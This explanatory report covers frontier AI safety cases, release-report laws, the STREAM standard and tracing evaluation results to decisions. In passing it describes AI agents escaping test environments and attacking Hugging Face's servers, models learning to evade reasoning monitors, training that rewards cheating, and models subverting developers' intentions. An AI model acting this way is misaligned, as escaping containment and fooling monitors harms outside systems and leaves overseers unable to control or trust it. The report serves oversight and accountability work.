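Their pattern for discovery-driven evaluation addresses the problem that developers find out what a model can do only after training it. A developer can't list every hazard at the start, as an engineer might for a brake, so it has to search for abilities and failures, and each discovery can change what the safety case must cover. OpenAI did something like this when it wrote new tests for the failures that staff had found in its long-task model. Because the argument depends on how thorough the search was, the case needs evidence about the search as well as its results.

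The marginal-risk pattern applies when there is no accepted standard of correct behaviour. The developer argues that the new system is no worse than what people already use, as Anthropic partly did for Claude Opus 5. Lee and colleagues point out that the existing human or automated system was often never formally certified either. A comparison can then show that the new system is no worse than an old one whose safety nobody has established. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system for evaluating government tenders. The officials who previously did this work would be an obvious baseline, but their errors may be as hard to count as the AI system's.

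In the threshold-based acceptance pattern, a developer sets a limit on risk and argues that its estimate of the risk is below that limit. The misuse example follows this pattern. The threshold makes the decision rule clear, but the developer still has to justify the limit and show that the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by more than the gap between the two.

### From release to training

The misuse example covers a model that is about to go on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, so a safety case written for release would have come too late.

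OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives the attack and the early signs of Astra's abilities as the two main reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. Before the attack, the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. It then began requiring monitoring for all such training and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff who receive a top-priority alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly described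 risks as now emerging earlier, during development.

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model had reached the Critical level. Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.

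The technical part of the guidance covers alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should find and fix training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it. Developers should use checkpoints from frontier training to attack their own test environments and find gaps before a model does. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. If nobody answers an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

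*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the safety case is reviewed. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If a new problem might invalidate the argument (a defeater), such as a newly found security flaw, the company should immediately activate a plan to pause all affected runs. After a serious incident, the developer should investigate the cause and publish its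 findings.

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" because it doubted they could match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Lee and colleagues explain why that rigour is hard to reach. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a precise specification, can analyse how each part might fail, and can usually expect the same input to produce the same output. Once they validate the design, the safety argument largely holds until someone changes the design. But nobody writes a full specification of a frontier model's behaviour, and prompts, tools and further training can all alter its risks.

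By November, OpenAI had written that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. But The Indian Express reports that the September guidance covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A company could follow it fully and still need a separate argument for release.

### Arguing towards the wanted answer

A developer that writes its own safety case wants it to support release. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, predicts that commercial pressure and vague standards will together let dangerous models through with "a stamp of approval". At OpenAI, for example, two employees warned executives that security was inadequate months before the company's models escaped their test environments. The executives replied that tests had to move as quickly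 as possible to release the models on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which carried an investigation by New York Times reporters. Executives who set aside a direct warning to meet a deadline may also accept a weak safety case.

OpenAI addresses this problem with the written dissent and the vetoes. They should help, because a reviewer who ignores a recorded objection will have to explain why if the objection proves right. But the dissenter cannot block the run, and those who can are senior staff at the company that wants to continue it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power is not limited to one level of management.

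Dissent also requires people who feel free to disagree. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that communications around the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's reply that the three had mishandled sensitive information and reports its denial that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Even if OpenAI is right about the reasons, an employee asked to write a dissent may now be more cautious.

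Having outsiders challenge the safety case is a better remedy, since they have less to gain from the release. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as complementing its safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can find one of these claims false without judging whether the whole model is safe. Whether such a finding would stop a release depends on who has the power to stop it.

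### Numbers nobody can measure

Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, and might treat one company more leniently than another for reasons unrelated to safety.

Clymer and colleagues concede part of this. They call their risk model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and accept that some of its assumptions are false. They reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, and that a developer can choose pessimistic values where it is unsure. But pessimistic errors compound when the inputs are multiplied together. If each of five inputs is twice its true value, the risk estimate is 32 times too high. A company that keeps getting false alarms may start ignoring them.

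A developer can learn more from the calculation by varying the inputs than by defending a single result. If the risk stays below the threshold across every plausible value, the uncertainty doesn't matter much. If a plausible change in one input reverses the conclusion, as halving the delay did in the example above, the developer has not shown that the model is safe, but it knows which measurement to improve. The developer still has to use judgement, but critics can see which judgement the conclusion depends on.

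### Failures that nobody listed

Most safety cases work through a list of dangers, so they don't cover any danger missing from the list. Mowshowitz has this worry about OpenAI's guidance, which asks for a complete account of residual risks. He does not think that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The misuse example has the same weakness in its first claim, where experts judge that only one route to harm matters. If they have overlooked another, the work on safeguards may be irrelevant.

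Long argues that established safety methods run into unsolved scientific problems when engineers apply them to advanced AI. Even the first step, drawing the system's boundary, is difficult. If a developer had drawn it around the test environment in July, it would have excluded Hugging Face's servers, which the agents reached.

One reply is to include protections that work against many failures, including unforeseen ones. Isolation can stop an agent from reaching outside systems whatever its reason for trying, and the ability to pause a run is useful in any emergency. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on isolation alone. Monitoring is a weaker reply than it may appear, because the guidance asks for systems that catch known types of misbehaviour. Mowshowitz suggests treating attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it or the model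 abandons it. This would be useful because near misses can reveal an item missing from the list before it causes harm.

### Stopping too late

Westover's remaining objection is that reviewers could predict perfectly whether a deployment would cause direct harm and still miss other risks. Thieves might steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building one, from a company that never deployed it. A company that slows down only after an unfavourable safety case may also be unable to stop quickly, or there may be too little time left to reach an agreement with other countries.

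Safety cases for training partly answer this objection by moving the review earlier. They leave open how fast the company should improve its methods between reviews, and whether its security is good enough to protect what it learns. Westover would start with restrictions that don't depend on an argument about each model, such as a six-month delay before developers can use new models for AI research, while researchers improve the science of risk assessment. A fixed delay is easier to check than a safety case and harder to avoid through argument, but it would delay harmless models for as long as dangerous ones.

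## What a release report must contain

Outsiders can challenge a developer's safety argument only if the developer writes it down and lets them read it. The EU's AI Act, the Code of Practice that accompanies it, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all set out what frontier developers have to record about tests and safeguards. Only the Code also calls for an explanation of why the developer went ahead with a release, and that explanation goes to a regulator.

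### The European rules

Article 53 of the AI Act, which is binding, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the European AI Office or a national authority on request. An annex lists what every provider must describe: the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and release date, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data and its sources, and the computing power and energy used in training.

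The second part of the annex applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, which could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also describe how they evaluated them, including the criteria, metrics, results and method for finding the models' limitations. Where applicable, they must describe adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail, and adaptations such as alignment training.

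Most of this never reaches the public. The only thing every provider has to publish is a summary of its training content. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to information about its abilities and limits. Some providers of open-source models are exempt from parts of the paperwork, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

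The Act gives little guidance on how much detail is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, provides that guidance. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign must still comply with the Act. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must show this in some other way.

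A company that follows the Code's safety chapter writes a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, its versions, how people are likely to use it and how the developer intends it to behave. It gives the results of every relevant evaluation and explains how the testers ran and scored it, how they elicited the model's best performance, and how the score compares with that of humans where a comparison makes sense. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples are useful because a regulator can read them and notice that the model was refusing, cheating or misunderstanding the task, which an average score doesn't show.

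The developer then describes its safeguards and their limits and attaches any available reports by independent evaluators. If no outside evaluator took part, it has to justify that.

The Code's section on reasons for proceeding has three parts. First, the developer explains in detail why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed. Second, it names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Third, it describes how it made the decision and whether outsiders, including independent evaluators, influenced it.

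This is close to a safety case. The justification corresponds to the top claim and its supporting argument, and the conditions are defeaters (reasons the argument could fail) that the developer has identified in advance. For a model like Astra, OpenAI would have to explain why an 8.5% failure rate in refusals is tolerable given the other safeguards, how far those safeguards could weaken before it would no longer accept that rate, and who agreed. But the Code doesn't prescribe a form of argument or set a maximum risk, so a developer can satisfy it with a justification that a safety engineer would find weak.

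The AI Office should receive the Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days to finish the test documentation if it first sends an interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding. Further rules govern when the developer must update the report.

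The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

### California and New York

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a briefing from the law firm Jenner & Block, calls it the first US law to regulate frontier developers. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

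Before or when releasing such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website. The basic contents are a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use, none of which concerns safety testing.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their own published safety framework. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a few specified routes such as help with weapons or a model evading its developer's control. The developer can put all this in a system card instead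 of a separate document, so Astra's card could serve as its transparency report.

Because of the revenue limit, a well-funded start-up could release a model as capable as Astra without having to publish any test results. The word "summaries" is also vague, so a large developer can comply without stating how many tasks a test contained, which version of the model was tested or how uncertain the score is.

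California's government gets some information that the public does not. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and all frontier developers report critical safety incidents to it. These documents are exempt from public-records requests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state's law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to check it. The law is meant partly to produce evidence for better laws later, which is a good reason to make the disclosures comparable.

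The same report notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its final text closely follows California's. It requires a published framework and a transparency report at release, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. The bill New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 would also have made developers keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed both provisions.

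| Document | Reader and legal force | Tests | Safeguards | Outside evaluators | Reasons for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report (EU Code) | AI Office, with a summary for the public; voluntary | Results, methods, elicitation and random samples | Description, with limits | Their reports, or a justification for having none | Full justification, safety margin and conditions that would undo it |
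| Technical documentation (AI Act) | AI Office and national authorities, on request; binding | Strategy, criteria, metrics and results | Adaptations such as alignment training | External adversarial testing, where applicable | None |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | Public; binding | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results, from large developers | Summary of steps taken under the company's framework | Extent of their involvement | None |
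| Transparency report (RAISE Act) | Public; binding from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | None |

A developer could therefore comply with every binding rule in the table without telling anyone why it thought the release was safe. SB 53 comes closest to requiring an explanation, because a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. But that description covers only the general procedure, so the company can keep its reasons for releasing a particular model private.

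### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. They let the AI Office request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a provider is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a longer grace period, so a model's release date affects which duties already apply to it.

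The AI Office first used these powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers the Commission has not named and covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined informal talks about compliance. In October, Arab48 also reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but it linked that figure to safety measures, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about safety.

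A request for information is a preliminary step, and receiving one doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. But the company may face a fine if its answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and if they are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

In the first dispute over California's SB 53, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI rejected the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

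California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over its testing, not over a release. The case concerns the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which deals with conduct that harms a whole community. Neither claim depends on SB 53, but it could still play a part because plaintiffs can use the ban on "unlawful" practices to sue over violations of other statutes.

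Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regards this gap as a mistake. The law's definitions probably explain the gap. A model's escape from control counts as a critical safety incident if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was. A model's deception of its developer also counts, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The penalties also suggest that SB 53 did not apply. It allows up to $1 million per violation, whereas the state is asking for $2,500 per violation against each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A prosecutor with a strong claim under SB 53 would presumably have used it.

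The suit still matters for release documents. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control, and that it didn't follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on the allegations, but if one agrees with the state, developers could be liable for their safety statements under ordinary consumer law, even without a statute that regulates AI. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

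Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had filed their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and seeks a court order, not money.

### STREAM

The laws don't specify what a good description of a test should contain. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives the most detailed guidance so far. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It is voluntary and covers only benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks. It doesn't cover trials with human participants or red teaming. The same ideas would also apply to tests of cybersecurity or AI research.

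STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. On each criterion, a report gets full credit, partial credit for meeting a stated minimum, or no credit. The table shows the main requirements beside an example entry that would meet most of them. The test in the example and all its numbers are invented.

| Group | What the developer states | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger in question, the result that would rule it in or out, and a sample question | The test concerns help for novices whose virus cultures fail. A 95% interval entirely below the experts' average would rule out expert-level help. One question and answer follow. |
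| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions, origin of the marking criteria, and who or what graded | 120 short-answer questions. Two virologists wrote the marking guide. An AI grader matched human graders on 94% of 200 answers. |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, and methods | The release version with refusals disabled, web search, and prompts that two staff refined over a week. |
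| Performance | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | An average of 31% over five runs, with a 95% interval from 23% to 39%. The score without web search was 24%. |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were, how they worked and how they did | Twelve virologists with internet access and a bonus for accuracy averaged 45%. |
| Interpretation | Conclusion, what would refute it, forecast, time for review, and disagreements | The model is below expert level. An outside team scoring 45% with it would refute this. The next model may reach 45%. Staff had nine days to review the results, and one disagreed. |

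The last group can apply once to a whole set of tests. If a developer shortened the entry to "the model scored 31%, below expert level", it would be accurate, but readers could not tell whether the model had refused to answer, whether the experts had tried hard, or whether the company had chosen its standard after seeing the score. They would also lack the forecast, which may be the most useful part for a government that needs time to prepare.

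STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of the tests. McCaslin and colleagues compare it with CONSORT, a set of rules for reporting clinical trials. Such rules let other researchers see a trial's design and object to it, but they don't fix a badly designed trial.

### How published reports compare with STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, applied STREAM to three public reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers graded each entry independently, then all three met to settle differences, by majority vote where necessary. They also sent their grades to the companies and invited objections.

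The sample is small and makes the industry look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risk and had published enough to grade. Some competitors had published little or nothing. On the other hand, all three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the developers could not have followed it. The three researchers also helped write the standard, so they are expert graders but not neutral judges of whether its criteria are right.

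The overall results cover 23 criteria, fewer than the 28 on the checklist. For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those 16, at least one report met it in full. No report met the other seven, even partly. Individual reports did much worse than this combined result. The best entry in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and another entry in the same report met 8 of 22. The best entry for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19.

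The gap between 16 and these lower numbers is encouraging in one way, because a company could improve its report by copying what a competitor already does. For example, all three used versions of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without intervals. The seven criteria that no report met are a harder problem. No report included a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely which results would have refuted its conclusions. The last omission is probably the most serious.

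Missing details changed what a reader would conclude from the o3 report. It gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress, but OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models had reached its ceiling. OpenAI did not conceal this, since it stated which format it had used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but few readers would have guessed that the format mattered so much.

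The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see steady improvement but not how dangerous the model was. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took that test in its harder format. Even so, readers would judge a release quite differently if they knew the model was about as good as an expert, rather than only that it was better than the last one.

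For Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question. A reader therefore can't tell whether the model had to recall textbook facts or plan a series of difficult steps.

Reports have become longer since then, and outsiders have begun to organise them. Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents 28 cards from nine developers as trading cards, so that readers can compare them and look for gaps. It doesn't score the reports against STREAM. It also shows how a summary can mislead. The trading card for GPT-6 Astra, whose system card is listed at 28,000 words, gives a score of 99.9 for ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models learn unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI, and 62.7% with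 the standard one. Both scores are genuine, but a reader who sees only the first will misjudge how Astra compares with models tested with the standard harness.

### Complete reports and strong evidence

A thorough report can still describe weak evidence. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave three time horizons, none of which METR trusted, so a reader learns a lot about the evaluation but very little about the model's true time horizon. The detail was still useful, because a report that gave only METR's usual figure of 11.3 hours would have looked much more solid than it was.

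A sparse report can also present strong evidence. OpenAI described only a few targets when it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and a grader using a checklist like STREAM's would have marked the announcement down. But once someone confirms that the two Chrome flaws Astra found are real and new, readers don't need to know the number of attempts or the wording of the prompts to accept that the model can find such flaws.

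When a model fails a test, each detail missing from the report leaves another possible explanation for the failure, such as a poor prompt or an active filter. Full reporting therefore matters most when a developer cites the failure as reassurance, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from leaving details out.

### What a developer may leave out

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this from the public. A list of dangerous questions with correct answers could help someone build a weapon, and a detailed account of a broken safeguard carries a similar risk. Publishing a whole test also lets later models learn the answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

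Developers sometimes leave out more facts than these reasons justify. An attacker would probably not benefit from knowing the number of questions, the confidence interval, the model version or how a company recruited its experts. Publishing sample questions is riskier, but Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can black out the dangerous words and still show the kind of task, and that publishing one example does little harm to a private test.

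McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a report can leave out dangerous details and rely on an independent body's statement about them. STREAM gives such a report the same credit as one that publishes the details, so developers aren't penalized for withholding them. The outside body needs enough expertise and time to understand what it receives, and readers have to trust its word. SB 53 takes a simpler approach. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers at least know that something is missing, and an investigator can ask for the full text later.

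Competition is a weaker reason to withhold safety results than to withhold other kinds of information. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California at the end of 2025 over a different law, which requires developers to disclose their training data. It argued that such data are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That is plausible, because a competitor who knew what data a developer used could copy its approach. But a competitor would gain much less from learning that a model failed 83 of 120 virology questions.

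To interpret a low score on a dangerous-capability test, readers need to know about the prompts and tools the developer used to elicit the model's best performance. The developer may want to keep these secret, because they may also make its commercial products work well. It could still describe the effort by stating how many people worked on elicitation, for how long, with what kinds of tools, and how much the score rose as a result. If the score was still rising when they stopped, the developer should say so, because the model's true limit is then probably higher than the reported score.

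Companies may also withhold information about risks because they fear lawsuits, though they are less likely to admit it. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs build their case largely on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that describing risks frankly invites costly lawsuits. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can avoid making them by saying very little.

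These arguments are all weaker for regulators, who can keep a document confidential. Even so, California's experience suggests that regulators may not get the full text. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced at the end of September that the state had formally demanded information from OpenAI. In its complaint seven weeks later, the state alleged that the company had replied to its subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state also says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that would have been relevant to any reader of its release documents.

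## Tracing a result from requirement to decision

A reader who receives a full report still needs to know where each number came from. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, withdrew it, and put it back up later that afternoon with some of the numbers changed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% in a copy from three hours later, and 4.2% again by the following evening. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimates.

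That may be true, and some of the other changes favoured Anthropic's models. But two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" of the hallucination test and didn't even include the number of questions, so outsiders couldn't tell which run had produced the 2% or why OpenAI had used that figure for a few hours.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. People examining a release need to trace in both directions. A sceptic starts from a published sentence and works back to the score, the raw test run and the model version. An auditor may start from a requirement, such as a limit in the company's safety framework, and work forward to the test, the result,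 the reviewer and the decision that followed.

### Matching results to requirements

In requirements engineering, engineers write down what a system must do and check that it does. They give each requirement an identifier and word it so that a test can show whether the system meets it. They keep a table that links every requirement to its tests and every test to a requirement. Makers of aircraft software and medical devices have long kept such tables, partly because the tables make gaps easy to see.

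A requirement without a result is a warning because the possible explanations differ so much, and an outsider can't tell from the gap alone which one is true. Perhaps nobody ran the test, the test harness crashed, or the model did badly and someone left the score out.

A result without a requirement raises the opposite worry, that the developer chose the test after seeing how the model did. Suppose scores on repeated runs of a test have a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of five runs will on average be about 2.3 points above the model's true average, so a developer that reports only its best run will overstate the model's ability even if every score is real. The Stanford researchers call rerunning tests under different conditions to maximise scores "benchmaxxing". On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would be tempted to report the lowest run instead.

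A result may also have no matching requirement because the test uncovered a danger that nobody had foreseen. In that case, the developer should write a new requirement, much as OpenAI wrote new tests for its long-task model. The mismatch gives an auditor a reason to ask for an explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone did something wrong.

### A worked record

The following record is invented. It would be a single row in a developer's table, turned on its side here to make it readable.

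| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | CYB-07: before release, show that the model does not need the stricter cybersecurity safeguards |
| Threat | An unskilled attacker uses the model to break into a small company's network |
| Threshold | The stricter safeguards apply unless the whole 95% interval is below 20%; set on March 2 |
| Test version | Intrusion set 3.2, with 150 independent tasks |
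| Model version and hash | Checkpoint R-41, hash 9f2c…71 |
| Harness and settings | Agent harness 5.0, refusals off, high reasoning effort, up to 2 million tokens per task, one attempt |
| Log | Run 0318-B, with 150 transcripts |
| Score with interval | 18 of 150, or 12% (7% to 17%) |
| Reviewer | A named engineer from another team, who read 40 transcripts and found no refusals or cheating |
| Decision | The head of safety approves R-41 for release with standard safeguards, March 24 |
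| Published claim | "The model completed 12% of our intrusion tasks, below our limit of 20%." |

A reader who doubts the published 12% can find run 0318-B, count the successes and read the failures. Starting from CYB-07, the reader can also see that the company set the threshold before the test, and who checked and accepted the result. The record includes details that the published sentence leaves out, such as the interval and the limit of 2 million tokens, which matters because an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

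The hash is a short string that a program computes from the file of weights. Changing even one weight will, for all practical purposes, always change the string. Two people can therefore check that they have the same model by comparing hashes, without showing each other the weights.

Suppose the hash in the log of run 0318-B belongs to R-39, a checkpoint from two weeks earlier. R-39 still scored 12%, and the reviewer's reading of the transcripts still applies to it. But nobody can conclude from this record that R-41 is below the limit, and the head of safety has approved a model that the developer has not tested against CYB-07. The extra training may not have changed the model's ability to carry out intrusions, so R-41 isn't necessarily dangerous, but the developer has to run the test again or produce separate evidence that the two checkpoints are equivalent. Both numbers in the published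 sentence are correct, but the sentence is misleading because "the model" refers to R-39, which customers will never use.

Real companies have had similar mismatches. In its launch post, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal version of ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then told Forlini it might change the score back, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

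### Why the harness belongs in the record

In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, the test built on unfamiliar games, with a score of 99.9%. It did not name the harness in that sentence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives twelve scores for Astra on the same set of semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
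|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

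The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in reasoning effort as well as in harness. Changing only the harness shifts the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. A record should therefore include both the harness and the effort setting. The missing effort setting may also explain why, as Forlini noticed, Astra's score changed after an advance draft of the launch post. The draft gave 98.6%, the adapter's score at maximum effort, while the later figure matches its score at high effort. OpenAI stated on the page that it reports the best score at any effort, so it may have switched to the better of two real results.

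When scores are reported without the harness, readers also compare the wrong numbers. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Those figures make Astra's score almost 13 times Sol's, but with the standard harness for both models, the ratio is about eight. That is still an enormous improvement, but the first comparison credits the model with gains that came from the software around it.

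Before Astra's launch, OpenAI had raised the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions. It scored 38.3% with its reasoning retained and compaction turned on, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI recommends these settings, which match its own products, for comparing models.

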